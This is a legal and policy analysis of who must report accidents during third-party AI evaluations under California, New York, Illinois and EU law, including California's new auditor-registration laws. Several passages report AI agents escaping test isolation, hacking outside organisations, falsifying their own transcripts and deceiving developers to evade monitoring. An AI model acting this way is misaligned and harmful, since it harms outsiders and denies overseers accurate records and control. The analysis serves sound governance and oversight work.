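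None of the state definitions mentions agents. Under ordinary agency law, a court can sometimes treat what an agent knows as known to the company it acts for. If an evaluator counted as the developer's agent, the developer's duty to report might start earlier, but the evaluator would not gain a duty. The AI Act does have a formal kind of agent, the authorised representative, whom a provider based outside the EU must appoint to deal with the AI Office. An evaluator would take on that role only by agreeing to it in writing.

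Only the Illinois law mentions contractors, and it does so once. The annual audit it requires must assess the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for implementation by the developer, "its employees, and its contractors". An evaluator working under contract could count as a contractor, so an auditor might reasonably ask how the developer supervises the evaluator. The developer has to answer the auditor's questions and pay any fine.

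New York's rule-making clause comes closest to binding evaluators. The office that administers the RAISE Act can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident, and the clause doesn't specify who would have to provide the information. The office could probably require developers to pass on what their evaluators told them. A rule that bound evaluators directly would be easier to challenge, because the office can only make rules that implement the Act, and the Act's duties and penalties apply to developers.

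### How evaluators appear in the state laws

A large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. These requirements are the same in California, Illinois and New York, except that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while the other two states require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

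A state can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, so the framework could do more than it first appears to. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to use only evaluators that report accidents to it within 24 hours. If the developer then hired Northgate without asking for such reports, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But SB 53 doesn't require this promise, and a developer could comply by describing its use of evaluators in general terms, without mentioning accidents.

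Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. This makes testing easier, since a developer would otherwise have to publish its transparency report before an evaluator could start work. It also means that no one has to publish anything when a developer first gives an outside firm a model with its safeguards switched off.

State rules on honesty also apply only to developers. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. This rule would not cover Irregular's claim that the break-ins were "not materially separate incidents", even if the claim were misleading and concerned a catastrophic risk.

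An evaluator can still report voluntarily. California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for frontier developers or any "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, and Northgate would presumably count as a member of the public. Its report would carry less weight than a developer's, because the office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. New York and Illinois make the same distinction. A testing firm with the only complete logs of an accident would therefore have the same standing as any other member of the public. Its contract with the developer might also forbid it to report.

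### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The European Code of Practice has far more on outside testing, nearly all of it about the developer's duties to the evaluator. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute says developers are exempt if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. METR adds that developers should bring in evaluators for each new frontier model and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable ones.

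The evaluators should have enough information, computing power and staff, as well as adequate access to the model. That access may include its chain of thought, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and the version with the fewest safeguards. METR reports a recommended minimum of 20 business days for testing before release, while Irregular said it usually had 48 to 72 hours. If developers followed the recommendation, evaluators would have more time to check connections and read logs, so the access terms might prevent some accidents even though they don't deal with reporting.

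In return, evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Good security might keep a test network closed, but confidentiality gives an evaluator a reason to disclose less after something goes wrong.

Under a separate part of the Code on monitoring after release, developers should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models and publish how they choose them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers should not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish the results. This protection applies only if evaluators handle sensitive data responsibly, avoid creating public safety hazards and follow a responsible disclosure policy, among other conditions. The policy should generally allow publication within 30 business days.

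These conditions come closer than anything else in the Code to governing an evaluator's conduct. An evaluator that let a model copy a dental supplier's customer list would arguably breach the condition on sensitive data. The developer could then take legal action or withdraw access, which gives the evaluator another motive to keep quiet. Responsible disclosure normally means telling a developer privately about a flaw in its product before making the flaw public. In that sense, it would cover Northgate's findings about the model but not the fault in Northgate's own network.

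### Experts who work for the Commission, and notified bodies

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to judge compliance when the provider's information isn't enough. The Commission may appoint experts to do this for it, but *Article 68* requires, among other conditions, that they be independent of any provider. Irregular would probably not qualify because its income comes from developers.

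Some of these experts may come from a scientific panel of 60 people, whose appointment the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the panel's rules, the Commission pays members for tasks they carry out at the AI Office's request. If a member had an accident during a test, the Commission, as the client, could require an account of it. This solves the reporting problem only for tests that the Commission orders, and it did not order the ones that went wrong in 2026.

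The AI Act does put information duties directly on notified bodies, another kind of outside assessor. National authorities designate these organisations to certify certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems, before they go on sale. Under Article 45, a notified body must tell the authority that designated it when it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate, and must report any circumstances that affect the conditions for its designation. It must also share negative results with other notified bodies that assess the same kinds of system.

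Article 31 makes suitable cybersecurity one of those conditions. A notified body that discovered it had left a test network open to the internet might therefore have to inform the authority, at least if the lapse was serious enough to put its designation in doubt. So European legislators were willing to make an outside assessor report on itself even though the provider was paying for the assessment. The duty is narrower than a duty to report accidents, since it sets no deadline in days and doesn't require the notified body to contact anyone it has harmed. It also doesn't apply to Irregular, because notified bodies have no role in testing general-purpose models.

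### Why legislators chose the developer

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties on developers than the later SB 53, and convened a working group to suggest an alternative. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025, and a California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as an attempt to implement it. The analysis called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

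The working group's report listed third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information as key ways to increase transparency. A similar sentence in SB 53's findings mentions the other two but omits third-party evaluations. Another finding concerns the value of incident reports for monitoring AI's effects "post-deployment". Legislators seem to have thought of incidents as happening once a model is in use, and of evaluators as a source of information about models. That would explain why they gave reasons for regulating developers but none for leaving evaluators out.

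The most obvious of those reasons is that the developer controls the model. One of SB 53's findings is that safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". Focusing on developers makes sense for most decisions about a test, because the developer chooses who gets the model and which safeguards to switch off. The developer can also end the test immediately, as Anthropic did when it stopped all its cyber evaluations in July.

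But controlling the model doesn't give the developer control over the evaluator's network, and OpenAI and Meta depended on Irregular to tell them what had happened there. The developer's control over the model is a good reason to hold it responsible for the tests it orders, but a weaker reason to make it the only party that has to report.

A second advantage of regulating developers is that they are few and easy to identify. SB 53's findings don't include this argument explicitly, but one of the law's requirements suggests it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell in advance if the definitions cover them and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on computing power or revenue meets both criteria fairly well.

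Evaluators with access to unreleased models are also few, and regulators could find some of them by reading the developers' transparency reports. Supervising one might even save effort, since California could have learned about problems at four developers from a single report by Irregular in July. The difficulty is deciding which testers to cover. Anyone with a subscription can test a released model, including students and hobbyists, and no figure comparable to 10^26 operations separates them from a professional firm. A law could instead cover testers who had access to an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat academics. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they carry out academic research on AI.

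Legislators also worried about small companies. SB 53's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor of the Illinois law described it as setting expectations for the largest developers. Most evaluators are much smaller than the developers they work for. If each evaluator had to write a framework and pay for an annual audit, some might stop testing.

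An incident report is a much lighter burden than a framework. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state already expects frontier developers with revenue below $500 million to report incidents, but exempts them from the framework. These aren't tiny companies, given what it costs to train a model at that scale, but the legislature evidently thought a smaller firm could manage reporting. An evaluator would spend more on searching its logs for incidents than on reporting them.

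## Which incidents must be reported, and when the clock starts

Even if California, New York and Illinois had extended their reporting duties to evaluators, Irregular would probably have had nothing to report about the 2026 break-ins. The state laws define a reportable incident mainly by deaths, injuries and enormous losses, and nobody has disclosed any from those tests. European law may cover more, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), finds serious limits there too.

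### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
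3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Property can be intangible, so stolen data could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share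 price could not.

An unsupervised cyberattack by a model does not by itself mean that a catastrophic risk has materialised, because the law defines that risk partly by the size of the loss. A break-in that costs one company a few thousand dollars is far below the threshold. LawAI also reads this category as covering only harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that doesn't require anyone to come to harm. Its exclusion is sensible because evaluators deliberately test whether models will deceive their developers, and without it, each test that elicited deception could require a report. The exclusion is also fairly narrow. It probably wouldn't apply if a model had deceived its developer during one of Irregular's exercises, because those were meant to elicit hacking.

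However, the model has to deceive the developer, and the controls it evades have to be the developer's. A model that falsified Northgate's logs would have deceived Northgate. Whether it had also deceived the developer might depend on how much the developer relied on those logs for its own monitoring, but the law doesn't address this.

OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face is a stronger case for the fourth kind. OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and from each other, and some falsified their own transcripts. Even so, LawAI called it "far from clear" whether the state laws would have required a report. One difficulty is that the incident must have materially increased catastrophic risk, which LawAI says a developer cannot judge with confidence.

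The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois law define the same four kinds of incident as California's law, almost word for word. The states differ mainly in deadlines and recipients. California requires a report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York requires a report to an office within its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, but the developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

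All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But this rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a model escapes from a test and gets into the computers that control a hospital's ventilators. Until a patient is hurt, the event doesn't fit any of the first three kinds of critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty wouldn't apply unless the model had also deceived its developer. This reading follows from the wording of the rule, though a court might resist it because it defeats so much of the rule's purpose.

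### The European definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, under which an AI system must malfunction or be involved in an incident, and this must cause one of four outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

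- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident that leads to none of these does not have to be reported. The European Commission (2025) noted in its September draft guidance that the Act contains no duty to report mere "incidents".

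The definition covers AI systems, which are products built for some use, but the reporting duty here falls on providers of the underlying models. LawAI explains that legislators wrote the Act with systems in mind and added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, without adapting the definition. For systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a stolen database might not count as harm to property in Europe, although it could in California. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle the question. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the guidance covers only high-risk systems, not the separate duty on model providers.

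The Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines for general-purpose models treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. The Code of Practice includes such breaches too, and sets deadlines for the first report, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lays out:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
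|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory must report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The state laws say only that a developer "may" amend its report. The difference would matter in a case like Anthropic's, where the first public account left out some of the damage.

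Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A provider could also argue that the Code can't add a kind of incident that the Act leaves out, since the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. LawAI still finds the Commission's broader reading compelling, because serious incident reports exist to tell regulators about systemic risks, and cyberattacks are one of those risks. Because only the Commission enforces these rules, its reading will probably prevail unless somebody challenges it in court.

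### One break-in under all four laws

Suppose that in spring 2027, when all four laws are in force, Northgate tests a model that developer A already sells in the United States and Europe. Developer A is a large frontier developer and has signed the Code. As in the original Northgate case, a network left open by mistake lets the model guess a dental supplier's password and copy its customer list. Nobody is hurt. A Northgate engineer notices the breach on 17 May, but developer A doesn't hear about it until 12 July.

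In California, almost certainly nobody has to report the incident. Nobody touched the model's weights. The model did carry out a cyberattack, perhaps without meaningful human oversight, but the damage is far below $1 billion. It is debatable whether A or Northgate lost control of a model that was trying to hack as instructed, but this doesn't matter because nobody was killed or injured. The model also did not deceive A. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer is the same there.

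It is unclear whether the break-in would have to be reported in Europe. It fits best as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline, but the Commission's phrase "related to the model" could mean only attacks on the model or also attacks by it. LawAI argues that it covers both, because the Commission's examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code supports this reading, since it treats hacking by a model as a systemic risk.

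It is less clear that the breach is serious. LawAI suggests that some features of the Hugging Face attack are signs of seriousness, including how the models overcame their isolation and the roughly 700 agents that took part. In Northgate's test, a single model went through a connection that a person had left open, then guessed a password. One might reasonably conclude that this was a breach but not a serious one.

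The customer list could provide another reason to report. If it contains personal data about people in the EU, copying it may breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The deadline would then be 15 days. But someone would have to show that the model's conduct led to a breach of an obligation, and it isn't clear whether A, Northgate or the dental supplier would be in breach.

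| Law | Does the break-in have to be reported? | Who would report | To whom | Deadline if A's clock starts on 12 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | A | Office of Emergency Services | 27 July |
| New York, RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | A | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 15 July |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Almost certainly not | A | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 15 July |
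| EU, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful | A | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 17 July under the Code |
| EU, as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Doubtful | A | Same | 27 July under the Code |

A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, would have to report "without undue delay" instead of by a fixed date.

OpenAI's record shows how much discretion the European definition leaves to providers. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to LawAI, it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the registry for Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It did report its agents' takeover of a German wiki, even though nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked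 German wiki*. OpenAI has not explained which obligation that report was meant to satisfy, and it may have filed it just to be cautious.

Even if A reported the Northgate case, the people who most needed to know might not be told. None of the four laws requires A to tell the dental supplier. The Code requires A to identify the victim, but only to the authorities. The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. LawAI says that California's law doesn't allow officials to share a report with other developers exposed to the same failure. Northgate's other clients could therefore keep using the faulty network.

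### Models that are not yet on the market

The example assumed that A's model was already on sale, but much of an evaluator's work happens before release. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models before they reach the market, and TNW notes that the reporting duty also applies only once a model is on the market. Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

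LawAI is more hopeful that the Act applies, because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Act covers incidents that a model causes "directly or indirectly", so LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. It also argues that a report omitting the internal model would have left out relevant information. The argument wouldn't apply to a test in which every model is unreleased.

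LawAI also mentions a broader argument that the Act's duties apply throughout the development of any model intended for sale in the EU, although the Commission can't enforce them until the model is released. If that is right, A would have to report a break-in by a model it planned to sell in Europe next month, but perhaps not a break-in by a research model it planned to keep in-house.

The exemption also has an exception for real-world testing. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported that it is unclear how the exception applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. One could argue that the open connection turned Northgate's simulation into a real-world test, or that it did not because Northgate never intended one. The exception would be easier to apply if an evaluator had deliberately given the model internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute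 did in July 2026.

The state laws don't have a similar problem with unreleased models, because a model counts as a frontier model once it has used enough computing power, whether or not anyone can buy it. But the reporting duty would not cover a highly capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that public information doesn't show whether OpenAI's internal model was above or below that threshold.

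### Whose knowledge starts the clock

Northgate learned of the break-in on 17 May, and A learned of it eight weeks later, on 12 July. If the incident was reportable, A's deadline depends on which of those dates starts the reporting period.

The wording mostly supports July. In California, a frontier developer must report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", so the developer's own discovery starts the clock. The Illinois General Assembly was more explicit, starting the 72 hours when the frontier developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This can be earlier than the California date, because the developer doesn't have to be sure. Under the Code, time runs from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If A read in the news that someone had hacked a dental supplier, it would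 have no deadline until it had reason to connect the hack with its model.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists two events that can start the clock. One is the same as in Illinois. The other is "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", but the section doesn't specify who makes it. If Northgate's engineer wrote a memo concluding that the break-in met the legal definition, somebody could argue that A's 72 hours had begun. A court would probably reject this argument, since A can't meet a deadline that it has no way of knowing about.

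None of these rules refers to what the developer should have known. Anthropic's model broke into a company in January 2026, and Anthropic found the record in August. Under the ordinary meaning of the rules, a company hasn't discovered an incident merely because its files contain a transcript that nobody has read, so a developer could postpone its deadline by not reading its transcripts.

#### Could the law treat A as knowing what Northgate knew?

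American agency law sometimes treats a company as knowing what its agent knows. Generally, the two main conditions are that the agent has agreed to act on the company's behalf and under its control, and that the fact is relevant to the agent's work for the company. California's Civil Code has a version of this rule covering what an agent ought in good faith to pass on. The rule exists partly to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by having someone else receive bad news.

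A break-in during a test is clearly relevant to the test, but it is much harder to show that Northgate was A's agent. A firm that sells a service is usually an independent contractor, and many contractors are not agents. Courts look at how much control the client actually had, as well as what the contract calls the relationship. A may have written the prompt, chosen the safeguards and kept the power to stop the test, all of which suggest some control, but Northgate designed and ran the network.

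An evaluator's independence also counts against treating it as the developer's agent. Under the definition the European Commission published with the Code, an independent external evaluator reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control and has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm that met this definition could hardly be acting under the developer's control. An evaluator that depends on developers for its income might not meet it, but depending on a client's fees doesn't by itself make a firm the client's agent.

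Even if Northgate was an agent, A would have another defence. Courts often refuse to attribute an agent's knowledge to a company when the agent was acting against the company's interests, and A could argue that Northgate hid the accident to protect itself. This exception is usually narrow, and it may fail if Northgate was otherwise doing the work A had hired it to do. Where it succeeds, a client is less likely to be found to have missed the deadline if its evaluator concealed the accident deliberately.

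It is also unclear whether a developer is "discovering" an incident when only its agent knows about it. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include timely reports to government. But "discovering" normally refers to actual knowledge, and a court may hesitate to penalize a company that had none.

If the evaluator works at arm's length, A's clock most likely starts on 12 July. That could change if A's own staff helped run the test, or if A had given Northgate the job of watching for incidents on its behalf. If the clock started on 17 May, A would have missed the New York and Illinois deadlines on 20 May, the Code's five-day deadline on 22 May and California's on 1 June, all before it heard about the incident. A court in California could take this into account, because the penalty there depends on the severity of the violation. Northgate would owe nothing in either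 case.

### How an evaluator can report voluntarily

Northgate could report the break-in through the states' public reporting channels without waiting for A. But a report has to give "the reasons the incident qualifies", and Northgate would have none, because the break-in doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The report might also not stay confidential, since the exemption from public records covers reports "of a critical safety incident" and may not protect a report about something else.

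Northgate would also be taking a commercial risk, because A could respond to a report by hiring another firm. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Northgate's engineer has somewhat more protection. METR explains that California-based employees are protected from retaliation when they report their employer's suspected violations of any state or federal statute to a government agency. This could protect the engineer from Northgate if the engineer reasonably believed that Northgate had broken a hacking law, but it wouldn't stop A from dropping Northgate.

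The European Code is more encouraging because it requires signatories to tell users and "other third parties" about any existing direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities. Evaluators seem to be such third parties. METR also mentions an online tool that whistleblowers can use to contact the AI Office.

One passage in the Code could protect evaluators. As an example of a healthy attitude to risk, it mentions not retaliating, including through legal action, against "any person" who learns about systemic risks through work for the signatory and gives that information to the authorities. Northgate's staff could plausibly claim this protection if they reported A's model and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. But the passage is only an example in a voluntary code, so it would be unwise to rely on it against a confidentiality clause.

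The evaluator can also tell the police or the injured party, who can act whether or not the incident meets a statutory definition. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that Hugging Face itself told law enforcement about the July intrusion. Hugging Face could do so only because it had noticed the attack. The dental supplier hasn't noticed anything, so it depends on Northgate or A to tell it.

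### Proposals to widen the definitions

California may change its definition of a critical safety incident. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments to existing law, including a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

LawAI has proposed making several events reportable when they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed. They include an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to unreleased weights. LawAI prefers observable events like these because a developer can recognise them without estimating catastrophic risk. It would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including unreleased ones and those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

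A would then almost certainly have to report the break-in at the dental supplier. Because models sometimes go beyond their limits in tests, the change could also bring officials many reports of little importance. But a regulator would probably want to hear about actions against real organisations, like those in the UK AI Security Institute's test. A state could reduce the burden by letting developers group similar incidents, as the Code already does in some circumstances.

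LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they couldn't avoid the duty to report by not looking. This requirement would have given Anthropic a legal reason to search its transcripts sooner. It would help less when the evaluator holds the only useful logs, unless "reasonable procedures" included obtaining them. LawAI's proposals for California place the duty to report on the developer, so A's report would still depend on what Northgate chose to tell A.

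For Europe, LawAI suggests that the AI Office clarify that serious incidents include attacks by a model, and consider rewarding providers that report. One option is to protect those who report from sanctions, as aviation's safe harbour does. At present, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but providers are not promised leniency for what their reports reveal. A safe harbour limited to providers would not protect Northgate, which made the mistake that caused the accident and has the most to fear from admitting it.

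## New laws on AI auditors, and whether they cover evaluators

All the reporting duties described so far fall on developers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that place duties on auditors instead. AB 1405 creates a register that auditors will have to join, and SB 813 lets California give some of them a higher, voluntary status as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

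The laws would do little about an accident like Irregular's. They regulate audits of a developer's compliance, so they probably don't cover tests of what a model can do. Neither law requires even a registered auditor to report an accident in its own work.

Under the new laws, a firm's duties depend on the job it is doing, so a firm that does both audits and evaluations, like METR, could have duties in one project and none in the next. People can easily expect the laws to cover more than they do, because "auditor" and "evaluator" are often used interchangeably. For example, CalMatters, a California news site, described the state and dozens of countries as wanting mandatory audits "conducted by AI evaluators".

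### Registration and reports under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must list the California laws it audits under and any certifications it holds, and submit a standard operating procedure that identifies the auditing standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable. The agency will publish this information, except for trade secrets, along with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

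Independence rules also bar a registered auditor from having any financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, except reasonable pay for the audit. The people doing the audit can't look for a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

The rule most relevant to evaluators bars auditors from auditing their own work. If Northgate, the hypothetical testing firm, had run developer A's hacking tests, it couldn't later carry out a covered audit that required it to judge those tests. Developer A would have to hire another auditor, who might ask to see Northgate's logs.

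AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the audited company a signed report after a covered audit. The report must include the audit's scope and results, evidence for the results, and, where appropriate, suggested remedies for any deficiencies. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety procedures and what the auditor couldn't check. AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to publish the report or send a copy to the state.

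The auditor must keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years. This could help when an accident is discovered late. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 break-in, and a firm with no duty to keep records might have deleted its logs by then. But the duty covers only the records needed to support the audit's results, which may not include the log of a run that went wrong.

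The agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a report that the auditor broke the rules, and can obtain the information it reasonably needs. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General and, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem, remove the auditor from the register. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own. From 2029, a removed firm could no longer sell covered audits. That would be a serious penalty for a firm that depends on those audits for its income, but a firm that mainly tests models could continue most of its business.

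Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting the report and independence requirements if they follow their own profession's rules. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it passes the case to the state's Board of Accountancy.

### Independent verification organizations under SB 813

An independent verification organization (IVO) is an auditor that California has designated as having "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of an earlier version. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. IVOs can accept market-rate payment from the companies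 they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

This description suits evaluators such as METR better than accountants, because evaluators specialise in the risks of models. But SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, so an evaluator that never does compliance work seems ineligible. Another clause suggests otherwise, stating that an IVO doesn't have to conduct compliance audits "in order to register with the agency". The agency will have to resolve this when it writes the criteria. If it admits evaluators, they can choose whether to apply, and those that do will come under state supervision for the first time.

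The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take account of six kinds of problem, including misleading statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. One of the six, "lapses in cybersecurity", was missing from the version that the committee analysed, last amended on 16 June 2026, but was in the bill that passed on 30 August. The first reports about Irregular came out between those dates, but nothing in the text shows that they prompted the change. A test network left open to the internet would fit the phrase well, although legislators may have been thinking of theft of clients' secrets.

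Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, any changes to the information in its application, and changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. An IVO can redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity or public safety, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

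SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. The main legal incentive to do so is that an audit may count as evidence if someone later sues the developer. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that policymakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before regulating the organisations that do it.

BSA's objection is reasonable for audits, since California has built a system for supervising auditors without requiring anyone to use them. It is weaker for tests like Irregular's, which developers already order voluntarily and which have already harmed outsiders. The state could decide what a tester should do after an accident without making testing compulsory.

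### When the rules take effect

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its author's press release on the California State Senate website. Both laws originally gave the agency much longer to prepare, but Newsom shortened the deadlines nine days after signing the bills. The summary on Mondaq gives two dates for when the auditor register opens, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* shows that December is correct, because the May deadline applies to the criteria for IVOs.

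| Step | Deadline or start date in the law | Deadline in the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes IVO criteria and procedures | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the auditor register | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered firms can no longer sell covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

The order directs the agency to do its own work sooner, which the laws allow, but it doesn't change when the ban on unregistered audits starts. Starting the ban earlier would put a new restriction on private firms, which would almost certainly take another act of the legislature. So for about 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. AB 1405 applies most of the duties to any "registered AI auditor", so an auditor that registers early would apparently take them on at once, and a cautious firm might wait.

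### Which jobs count as a covered audit

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law. The definition changed considerably before the laws passed, in ways that mattered for evaluators.

In 2025, AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one carried out under a state statute that requires an independent audit of an AI system or model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. California had no such statute then, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that it still had none, so under the 2025 definition auditors would have had no covered audits to register for.

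The June 2026 version of SB 813 was much broader. It covered audits of whether a system or model complied with state law, and assessments under an "advanced safety standard". The state would have written these standards to cover risks beyond the legal minimum, including foreseeable misuse of a model and whether measures to prevent it were adequate. A test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack would have been covered if the evaluator followed one of the standards.

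The enacted definition leaves out those assessments and shifts the focus from the model to the company's controls over it.

A compliance audit is covered. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frontier AI frameworks, so if A hires a firm to check whether A followed its framework, the firm is assessing procedures that A needs in order to comply with SB 53.

These laws probably don't cover a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose Northgate asks A's model for help making a pathogen and grades the answers. The results may determine what A has to do next, for instance if A has promised to hold back any model that scores too high. But Northgate is measuring the model, and someone else would have to check whether A kept its promise. One could argue that the test is covered because it is a "process" that A needs in order to comply, but that would make it something for an auditor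 to examine rather than an audit.

The same reasoning applies to simulated cyberattacks like the ones Irregular ran. They didn't assess any of the developer's controls, so Irregular almost certainly wouldn't have needed to register to run them, even if AB 1405 had been in force.

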